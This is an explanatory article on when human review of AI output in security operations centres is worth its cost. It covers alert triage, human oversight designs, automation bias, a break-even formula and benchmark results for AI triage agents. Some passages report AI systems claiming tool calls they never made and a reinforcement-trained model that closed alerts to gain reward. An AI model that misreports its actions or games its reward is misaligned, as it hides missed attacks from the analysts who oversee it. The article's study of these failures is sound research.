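# Expert review in AI-assisted cybersecurity: when it adds value and when it becomes a bottleneck

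## How security operations work and where people review AI output

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates signs of attack and responds to attacks. Much of its work is judging alerts, which are automatic notices of possibly malicious activity. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. AI systems now do part of this judging, and they also investigate incidents, propose or carry out responses, and search software for flaws. Expert review means that a qualified person checks this output before anyone acts on it, or soon afterwards. A check can catch a mistake that would have left an intruder inside the network or cut off an innocent employee's access. It also takes an analyst's time, and the case has to wait until the analyst is free.

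### From log record to closed ticket

Suppose that at 02:14 someone logs in to the email account of an employee in a company's accounts department. The password is correct, but the login comes from a country where she has never worked. The mail service records the account, the time, the network address and the type of device. So far this is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard guidance on incident response, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. An event becomes an incident if it actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems, or violates law or security policy.

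The record goes to a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, 2025) describes a SIEM as software that gathers logs from across a network, compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity and applies detection rules. One rule might look for night-time logins from a new country, and in this case it produces an alert. Other alerts come from endpoint detection and response tools, which run on individual laptops and servers and monitor the programs running on them. In a survey of SOC staff by the training organisation SANS (2025), 85% of respondents named endpoint alerts as their primary trigger for response. Here, the endpoint tool can show whether the employee's own laptop was in use at 02:14.

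The alert opens a ticket, and a tier 1 analyst picks it up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attackers whom no alert has revealed. Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or investigate it further.

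Reaching that decision takes a lot of clerical work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university, where two doctoral researchers worked regular tier 1 shifts during a study of about 14 months. For a typical alert, an analyst looked up an outside network address in several reputation services and searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had communicated with it. The analyst then used an internal tool to convert that machine's temporary address into a hardware identity, and another portal to find the owner's name. Each lookup depended on the result of the one before. The systems did not exchange data, so the analyst became what the paper calls "the integration layer", copying values between browser tabs and spending only a small fraction of the time on the judgement itself.

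Most tickets end there, with a note that the activity was benign. Suppose, however, that a few minutes after the login, a new rule was added to the account that forwards invoices to an outside mailbox. The tier 1 analyst escalates the case, and a tier 2 analyst has to find out how the intruder got the password, what mail has left the company and which other accounts the same address has touched. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other victims leads teams to underestimate an incident, which can then continue elsewhere unnoticed. They also advise prioritising incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover, rather than by order of arrival.

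The next step is containment, which stops the attack from spreading. In this case, that means disabling the account and ending its open sessions. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform can do this with a playbook, a script of predefined steps for a given kind of event. The Australian guidance cautions that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and isolate it, disrupting the organisation's own services. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as quarantining malware, while also letting incident handlers choose actions manually. They note that senior leadership may make the decisions on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service. Once the account is contained, the team deletes the forwarding rule, resets the password, restores normal access, writes a report on what happened and closes the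 ticket.

### How AI entered this work

The older form of AI in the SOC is the classifier, a model that learns from past alerts and gives each new one a score. The SOC uses the scores to suppress alerts that are very probably harmless, or to rank the rest. Related methods group connected alerts, so the foreign login and the forwarding rule arrive as one case. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed work published between 2015 and 2026 and found many technically sophisticated systems of these kinds, but much less evidence about how they perform in working SOCs. Only a small share of their 87 core studies came from production or field settings.

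Assistants built on language models answer analysts' questions, while the analyst still leads the investigation. An analyst can ask in plain words which users logged in to a machine during the past week, and the assistant translates the request into the SIEM's query language. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the tool proposed the questions itself, which would help newer analysts who do not know where to start.

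An agent leads the investigation itself. It receives an alert, chooses a query, reads the result and chooses the next query, until it can write a report or reach a verdict such as benign or malicious. Hubbard contrasts this with the traditional playbook, which follows a fixed path and can break on a single unexpected input. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tests an intermediate design, in which models select some of their own actions within a defined sequence of steps. Researchers have also begun to test agents in conditions similar to real work. In the benchmark from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), each system starts from one alert and must search a live SIEM for evidence before it decides.

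Agents differ widely in what they are allowed to do with their conclusions. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC performs the chain of lookups and drafts a report, but it has read-only access to the SOC's systems, so a failed run wastes an investigation and changes nothing else. A human analyst still closes the ticket and is responsible for the decision. By contrast, the commercial agent described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself.

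Security teams have adopted AI faster than they have settled how to check its output. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning tools, and 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Most of the others used AI individually, without consistent validation, and Crowley sees a new risk in "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs and so has an interest in a high number, puts the share using AI for autonomous investigations at 39% in a survey reported in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026). Neither survey measured how well the tools or the reviewers performed.

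### Where a person can check

There are four points at which a person can review AI output, and the work differs at each.

The smallest piece of AI output that people review is the verdict on a single alert. For example, the AI attributes a 02:14 login to business travel and closes the alert, and a reviewer either agrees or reopens it. The reviewer can often decide from a few records, but one of them may be outside the security tools, in the employee's calendar.

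Reviewing an investigation takes longer because the reviewer has to judge a whole account of what happened. The AI may reason correctly from everything it found but still miss an email forwarding rule because it never queried the mail settings. The finished report may look correct, so to find the gap, the reviewer must know which searches a competent analyst would have run.

When reviewing a response action, the reviewer also has to weigh its consequences. For example, disabling a compromised account may be a poor choice if the account runs payroll that night and ending the intruder's session would be enough. Delay does the most harm here, because the intruder keeps working while the request waits for approval.

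Reviewing reported software flaws is a separate line of work. The AI examines a program and reports a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger by accident. The reviewer has to establish that the flaw exists, that an attacker could reach it, and that it is harmful enough to fix. There may be no intruder yet, and the people with the relevant knowledge are often the program's developers, who may not work in a SOC.

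### Counting the errors

The AI can make two kinds of error in any output that people review. A false negative, or miss, is a real attack that it labels harmless. A false positive, or false alarm, is harmless activity that it labels malicious. The table shows invented but plausible figures for an AI that triages 1,000 alerts, ten of which come from real attacks.

| | AI verdict: malicious | AI verdict: benign | Total |
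|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless activity | 40 (false alarms) | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all alerts that are malicious, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall, the share of malicious alerts that the AI flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged alerts that are malicious, is 8 of 48, or about 17%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because this AI is right on 95.8% of alerts, while a system that called every alert harmless would be right on 99% and miss every malicious one.

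The table also shows that the errors a reviewer can catch depend on which cases they read. An analyst who checks only the 48 flagged cases can clear up all 40 false alarms but will never see the two misses, which are among the 952 cases the AI called benign, a rate of one in 476.

Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, as cited by Ndichu and colleagues, reports that about 0.01% of daily alerts in a single SOC traced back to true attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would contain ten attacks. An AI with the same error rates as the one in the table would flag eight of them along with roughly 4,040 harmless cases, so about one flag in 500 would be real. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson pointed out more than two decades ago that when attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate intrusion detector produces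 mostly false alarms.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then studied the views of 21 in more depth. They found that most alerts described as false positives were benign triggers, which are alarms that correctly report what happened but have a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert about a foreign login is correct even if the employee was just checking her mail on holiday. A more sensitive detector would not help here, because a person or system has to know about the holiday.

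### In, on and out of the loop

SOC designs also differ in when a person reviews the machine's action, if at all. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares to disable an account but waits for an analyst to approve. With a human on the loop, the agent disables the account at once, while an analyst watches and can restore it. With humans out of the loop, nobody oversees individual cases, although someone may review the totals later. One SOC can use all three, perhaps letting software quarantine known malware unattended while leaving server shutdowns to a manager. Finer scales of autonomy exist, but these three terms cover most of the choices.

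The terms describe a system's design but don't specify what the person actually does. An analyst who approves every request within two seconds is formally in the loop but contributes almost nothing and delays the work.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

One reason for such empty approvals is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead an analyst to act wrongly, for example by disabling the account because the AI recommended it, even though the employee's manager has just confirmed her trip. It can also lead an analyst to fail to act, for example by never looking at the forwarding rule because the AI flagged nothing.

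The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on an AI's output as much as its reliability on that kind of case warrants. An analyst who distrusts every output and redoes every case gains nothing from the AI. Suppose an AI is right about 99% of logins through the company's remote-access service and 70% of logins by outside contractors. An analyst with calibrated trust would review the remote-access cases quickly and spend more time on the contractors. This requires separate accuracy figures for each kind of login, because a single figure for the whole system would hide the difference.

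People have struggled to supervise mostly reliable machines since long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automation can worsen the very problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then does the hardest work with the least practice. Skills decay without use, and rarely used knowledge becomes slow to recall. An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the plant's condition. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

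People are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies Bainbridge described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

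Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a SOC. Her operators had to control a physical process in real time, whereas an analyst can reopen a closed alert and read the same logs the AI read, provided the SOC has kept them. But a reviewer looking for one miss among 476 benign verdicts faces nearly the same vigilance task she described. Her point about skill may matter more over time. She observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Many analysts learn what normal activity looks like by doing Tier 1 triage, and the university SOC deliberately used it to train its students. If agents take over that work, the SOC will need another way to train people to recognize when an agent is wrong.

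Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made results worse because operators still worked out each decision themselves and also had to check the machine's answer. Similarly, Banstola and colleagues argue that automation in a SOC defeats its purpose if verifying the AI's answer to a ticket takes more effort than solving the case by hand.

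## When a human check is worth its cost

When an AI classifies an alert as harmless, a SOC can close it immediately or pay an analyst to review it first. A review is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the analyst's time and any mistakes the analyst introduces. These quantities can be combined in a formula for the AI error rate above which a review is worth its cost.

### The value of checking one benign verdict

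Let q be the probability that a benign verdict is wrong. The reviewer notices the error with probability d, the catch rate, and so prevents a loss L. On average, the check therefore prevents a loss of qdL. With probability 1 − q the verdict is right, but the reviewer overturns it anyway with probability r. That mistake costs K, which is mostly the time spent on a needless investigation. The reviewer's own time costs c in every case. The value of the check is

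value = qdL − (1 − q)rK − c

and it is positive when

q > (c + rK) / (dL + rK)

Suppose that a check uses $3 of an analyst's time, that reviewers overturn one correct verdict in ten at a cost of $20 each, and that a missed attack costs $10,000. The top of the fraction is then $5. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong verdicts, the bottom is $8,002 and the break-even error rate is about 0.06%, or one wrong verdict in 1,600. The break-even rate rises to 0.1% if they catch 50% and to 1% if they catch 5%, and if they catch none, the check loses money at any error rate.

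These inputs are illustrative, and a SOC would have to replace them with its own. It can calculate q as one minus the negative predictive value, a measure used in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* for the share of dismissed alerts that are benign. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, two of the 952 benign verdicts were wrong, so q was 0.21%. Checking all 952 would save money at a catch rate of 80% or 50% but lose money at 5%. The phishing trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) implies a d of 0.54 and an r of 0.14 for analysts who could see the AI's verdict.

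*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a nearly identical rule for software that reads financial documents, in which a check is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of an error by more than c/L. A single confidence threshold for all cases is therefore generally wrong, because fields in a document, like alerts, differ in how much loss an error would cause.

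### When the inputs are uncertain

The $3 in the example buys about two and a half minutes of labour at $70 an hour, the rate used in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019). SOC operators told the researchers that tier 1 analysts spent about ten minutes on a ticketed alert, or $11.67 of labour, and tier 2 analysts spent up to two hours. If a check takes ten minutes and each wrongly overturned verdict uses two hours of tier 2 time, the break-even rate with a 50% catch rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. The 952 verdicts in the example would then no longer be worth checking.

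The loss from a missed attack is much harder to estimate. The next table keeps the original values of c, r and K and changes only L.

| Catch rate | L = $1,000 | L = $10,000 | L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |

A tenfold error in L moves the break-even rate about tenfold, and errors of that size are easy to make. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach, but many missed attacks never become breaches, because they fail or a later alert exposes them. L would be $10,000 if one miss in 488 led to an average breach and the rest cost nothing, but about $100,000 if one in 49 did.

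An organisation that cares only about average cost should use the mean loss for L, even though most misses cost far less, because the formula is linear in L. If 99% of missed attacks cost $1,000 and 1% cost $1 million, the mean loss is $10,990. A SOC that used the typical loss of $1,000 instead would set its break-even rate about eleven times too high.

Published cost models differ more on this point than their mathematics would suggest. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and concludes that a SOC should escalate any alert with at least a 9.1% chance of being malicious. The example here uses a ratio of 500 to 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.2% under the same rule.

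A SOC that cannot estimate L can instead calculate how large the loss from a missed attack would have to be to justify review. In the earlier case, there are ten real attacks among 100,000 alerts, and the AI misses two. It returns about 96,000 benign verdicts, and checking each costs roughly $5 in time and mistaken reversals, or $480,000 in total. A reviewer with a 50% catch rate would find one of the two missed attacks, so checking every benign verdict makes sense only if a missed attack costs more than $480,000 on average. For most organisations, this is a strong argument against blanket review when attacks are this rare, but not against checking a riskier subset.

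### Reviewers who repeat the AI's mistakes

The formula leaves out the reviewer's overall accuracy, which doesn't determine how many of the AI's errors the reviewer will catch. Suppose an AI and an analyst separately review the same ten attacks and each miss two. The analyst would catch none of the AI's errors if both missed the same two attacks, all of them if they missed entirely different attacks, and 80% on average if their errors were unrelated.

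A more accurate reviewer can even be worth less than a less accurate one. Suppose the AI gives 10,000 benign verdicts, 20 of which miss an attack, and the costs are the same as in the first example. Reviewer A learned from the same playbooks as the AI and independently reaches the same verdict every time. A is right in 99.8% of cases but costs $30,000 and catches none of the attacks. Reviewer B catches ten of them but also overturns 998 correct verdicts, so B is right in only 89.9% of cases. B still leaves the SOC about $50,000 better off after paying for the review time and the needless investigations.

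The reviewer and the AI may make the same error because they lack the same evidence. If nobody collected the mail server's logs, for example, neither can find an attacker's forwarding rule. Some cases are also hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI, and proposes that hospitals audit how often clinicians and models fail on the same case. Such an audit needs cases whose true answer is known, which for a security operations center (SOC) means confirmed attacks.

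People still tend to make different errors from machines. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image classifiers label 4,800 images. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. They also showed mathematically that whether a mixed pair does best depends on these correlations and on the gap in accuracy between the partners. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

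Help from an AI can increase the overlap between reviewers' errors and the model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, panels of three raters were right on 36.7% of the items that one model got wrong. Panels that saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, were right on only 20.6% of them. In the worked example, that fall in the catch rate would raise the break-even error rate from 0.14% to 0.24%. When a model instead helped by splitting the task into parts, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% but raters corrected fewer of the model's errors, a decline that an organisation tracking only overall accuracy would have missed. The raters were not security analysts, and the study did not establish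 that the help caused the changes.

The catch rate also depends on how many errors the reviewer expects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers checked another AI's drafts, 30% of which were wrong. Reviewers told that the rate was 3% looked things up less and missed more errors. If human reviewers behave similarly, an AI's good reputation lowers d, and a SOC cannot assume that its catch rate will stay the same when the AI improves.

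### Experiments on human-AI combinations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the early evidence. It reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Most of the systems were older than today's language models, and in over 95% of them a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

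Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they underperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does in triage. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

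In one experiment in the collection, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor predictor of results in any particular SOC.

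Later work has mostly found the same average result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, finding 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35, although only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) routed each question to a person or an AI according to their confidence, which raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right where the AI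 was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

Other researchers dispute the pessimistic reading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and argued that most gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. A typical participant did about 30 trials in a single session and was never told the right answers. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone in conditions with feedback (0.12) and slightly worse in conditions without it (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so the lack of feedback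 is a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test.

Combining people and AI has also worked in individual studies. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model did about 10% better than the stronger of the two alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models did best, because the people and the models made different errors.

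In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give a formal account of these mixed results, in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone only if one can recognise and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found that people corrected the AI less when it was much stronger, which they call a "dominance trap".

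A SOC, however, should judge review by whether it saves money rather than by whether it beats the AI's accuracy. Review raises accuracy only if the errors it corrects outnumber the correct verdicts it overturns, that is, if qd is greater than (1 − q)r. Reviewer B falls far short of this but still saves $50,000, because a missed attack costs 500 times as much as a needless investigation. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly noted in 2024 that including people may be worthwhile if they reduce rare but very costly errors. The experiments are good evidence that reviewers often fail to correct an AI, but they do not settle whether the corrections reviewers do make are worth the money.

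### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula ignores delay because it assumes a catch prevents the whole loss, however late it comes. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) compared decision policies in a simulation with 144 combinations of costs and other assumptions. Postponing the decision by six hours was cheapest in 113 of them, but the model included no cost for waiting. Deciding immediately became preferable if an ongoing attack caused more than about 0.4% to 0.8% of the full loss per hour, which is $40 to $80 an hour on a $10,000 loss.

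An analyst's time is limited, so one check can displace another. With a catch rate of 50%, checking a verdict that has a 0.2% chance of being wrong is worth about $5, and checking one with a 2% chance is worth about $95. If the first check displaces the second, the SOC loses $90, even though the formula gives both a positive value. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when the number of reviews is fixed, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected savings first.

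Some checks are worth making because of what the SOC learns from them. It cannot measure q without examining some benign verdicts, and measuring a small error rate takes a large sample. If a perfect reviewer checked about 3,000 randomly chosen benign verdicts and found no errors, the SOC could be 95% confident that q was below 0.1%. A reviewer who catches half the errors would need to check about 6,000. Checks can also preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared automation would erode, provided analysts eventually find out whether they were right.

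Finally, a law, a contract or an insurer may require a named person to answer for a decision. The SOC must then do the check whatever the result of the formula, even though the requirement doesn't raise the catch rate. When such a requirement rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between an analyst with AI and one without it, and the experiments favour using the AI.

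## What AI triage gets wrong when it closes alerts alone

How much a reviewer can help depends first on how often the AI's benign verdicts are wrong. Several tests published in 2026 measured this by having AI systems investigate alerts whose cause the researchers already knew. Some systems dismissed more than half of the attacks, while others missed about 3%.

### Five approaches to the same 1,247 alerts

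*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) reports the most detailed test. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 from the attack, and had each agent investigate every alert and then dismiss or escalate it.

The researchers compared five common ways to organise an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches, then answers. ReAct uses each result to guide the next search. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine criticises and revises its own verdict. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it. AIDA, in the last row of the table, is the researchers' own design. Some of the counts were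 calculated from the study's reported rates.

| Approach | Attacks dismissed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 | Share of all alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 10.8% |
| ReAct | 116 | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 3 | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 65 | 14.0% |
| CoVe | 158 | 69 | 10.9% |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 18.4% |

Attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts, so a perfect system would have sent analysts that share. The five existing approaches sent fewer only because they dismissed so many attacks. A SOC that judged them by how much work they removed would have chosen Self-Consistency, which missed more than half of the attacks. Extra computation did not help, since CoVe processed over six times as much text as Direct-Prompt and did worst.

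All five approaches dismissed the same 26 attacks, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one approach. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have caught 88% of the attacks and sent 27% of all alerts to analysts.

### When a search finds nothing

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records, although an empty result shows only that one query matched nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

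Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 211 of these, or 18.4%, were attacks. Attacks made up almost exactly the same share of all alerts, so in this test an empty search was no evidence that an alert was safe. But agents dismissed the other 391 missed attacks after at least one search had returned records.

Dismissing an alert is riskier than escalating it because nobody may look at it again, yet agents using four of the five approaches ran fewer successful searches before dismissing alerts than before escalating them. Self-review made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and its review cut the number of attacks it escalated from 121 to 67.

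Sometimes the record an agent needs does not exist. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for tracing attacks, lists reasons including software that wrongly filters or merges logs, failed log collection, and tampering by attackers.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when the available logs change in *APTInvestBench*. They reconstructed attacks from published reports, hid them in ordinary activity and ran 11 models under seven logging conditions, such as endpoint logs only. On average, the agents retrieved enough records to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could prove, but their reports cited enough records for only 25.0%. In one endpoint-only case, an agent queried an unavailable web-access log and never found the endpoint records showing which program had created one of the attack's files.

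Agents using stronger models found more of the evidence. With all logs available, agents using MiniMax-M3 retrieved sufficient evidence for 59.0% of the provable actions, and those using GPT-6 Astra did so for 80.3%. These figures measure how complete an investigation was, so an agent that overlooked several actions might still have escalated the case.

### How AIDA challenges a provisional verdict

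AIDA divides an investigation among four components that share a permanent record of the evidence. The Strategist chooses the searches, and the Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs them and records whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a provisional verdict and cite its evidence. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and for missing facts that could change the verdict. The Judge then decides the case or orders another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds. It can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity, and can dismiss one only with evidence of an innocent explanation or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing it.

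In one case, the Strategist found seven successful mail logins to one account within three minutes and concluded, with 95% stated confidence, that the alert was a real attack. The Adversary objected that every login came from the same internal address and none had failed, as happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attacks, including 23 of the 26 that every other approach had missed. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time stopping a false alarm. The Strategist had therefore already proposed escalating all 218 attacks, and none of the 23 were caught because of the challenge. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same as the full system.

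The Strategist's instructions are a more likely reason for the improvement. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and tell the Strategist to try other searches when the first ones return little. They also warn that a scan may leave no trace beyond the alert itself, so a lack of related events does not mean the scan was harmless. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, and it always retrieved at least one record before deciding on an attack alert.

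The test data suited those instructions. The attacker scanned a site for hidden pages and WordPress flaws, which triggered two detection rules for web-server errors. Those rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. Anyone who knew this could have beaten AIDA by escalating every alert from those two rules. On most public websites, harmless visitors cause such errors too.

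AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, but missing an intruder with administrator rights is likely to do far more harm than missing a scan.

In a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two of 317 harmless ones. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web path that appeared only once in a larger scan, so it retrieved only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence.

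### A filter that also removed attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models at a later stage, after conventional software had combined weak signals into alerts. The test used a simulated company of 200 people, with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and devices involved. It could close the alert or leave it for an analyst.

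The two models tested, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, each closed about 90% of the false-positive alerts, reducing them from 32.7 a day to around three. But of the 59 scored alerts that showed the model part of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. One attack can set off several alerts, so Canale also counted the attacks left with no open alert. Of the 39 attacks the conventional software had detected, flash-lite removed 17 from the analysts' queue and Gemini 4 removed 12.

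Canale's two models were given real traces of an attack and classified them as harmless. Neither cited an event that was absent from its material, so a reviewer who only confirmed that the cited events existed would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to interpret the events independently. Elastic, a security software company, warns of a different failure, in which a model labels a malicious file clean after describing a database lookup that it never made. A reviewer can detect that by checking the record of the model's tool calls.

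When flash-lite lacked details such as each person's role, usual hours and registered devices, the share of all attacks that reached analysts through it fell from 30% to 21%. The quality of the alerts mattered even more. In one simulation, 37% of attacks reached analysts through Gemini 4 when the conventional software tracked risk separately for each person or device. That rose to 67%, with the same number of false alarms, when the software also linked related people, devices and services and used better-tuned detection rules.

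Canale also restricted which alerts the models could close. A fixed rule that let flash-lite close only lower-risk alerts, and only at high stated confidence, recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day. A more complete system sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks that still depended on its verdict over three simulated periods, but it lost four of 23 over three new periods.

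Training can also make a model close too many alerts. Canale trained a small model on labelled examples and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Canale tentatively suggests that the model earned more reward on average by closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. In the earlier cost example, the threshold for escalating an alert was a 0.2% chance.

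### SIR-Bench and its human comparison

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, April 2026) reports far fewer missed attacks for an agent developed at Amazon Web Services. The researchers took patterns from 129 past incidents and replayed variations of them in test cloud accounts, producing 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activities that looked suspicious. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the harmless cases, escalating the other 85. However, the paper's results by category add up to a rejection rate of only 69%.

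The agent did worst where it had the least evidence. It relied mainly on CloudTrail, which logs actions in an AWS account but not the programs running inside a machine. In cases about malicious files, the agent detected 96.3% of attacks but rejected only 47.8% of false alarms, so missing evidence does not make every agent more likely to dismiss alerts. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test in which models could take containment actions, GPT-5.2 identified the real threat but also took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of episodes.

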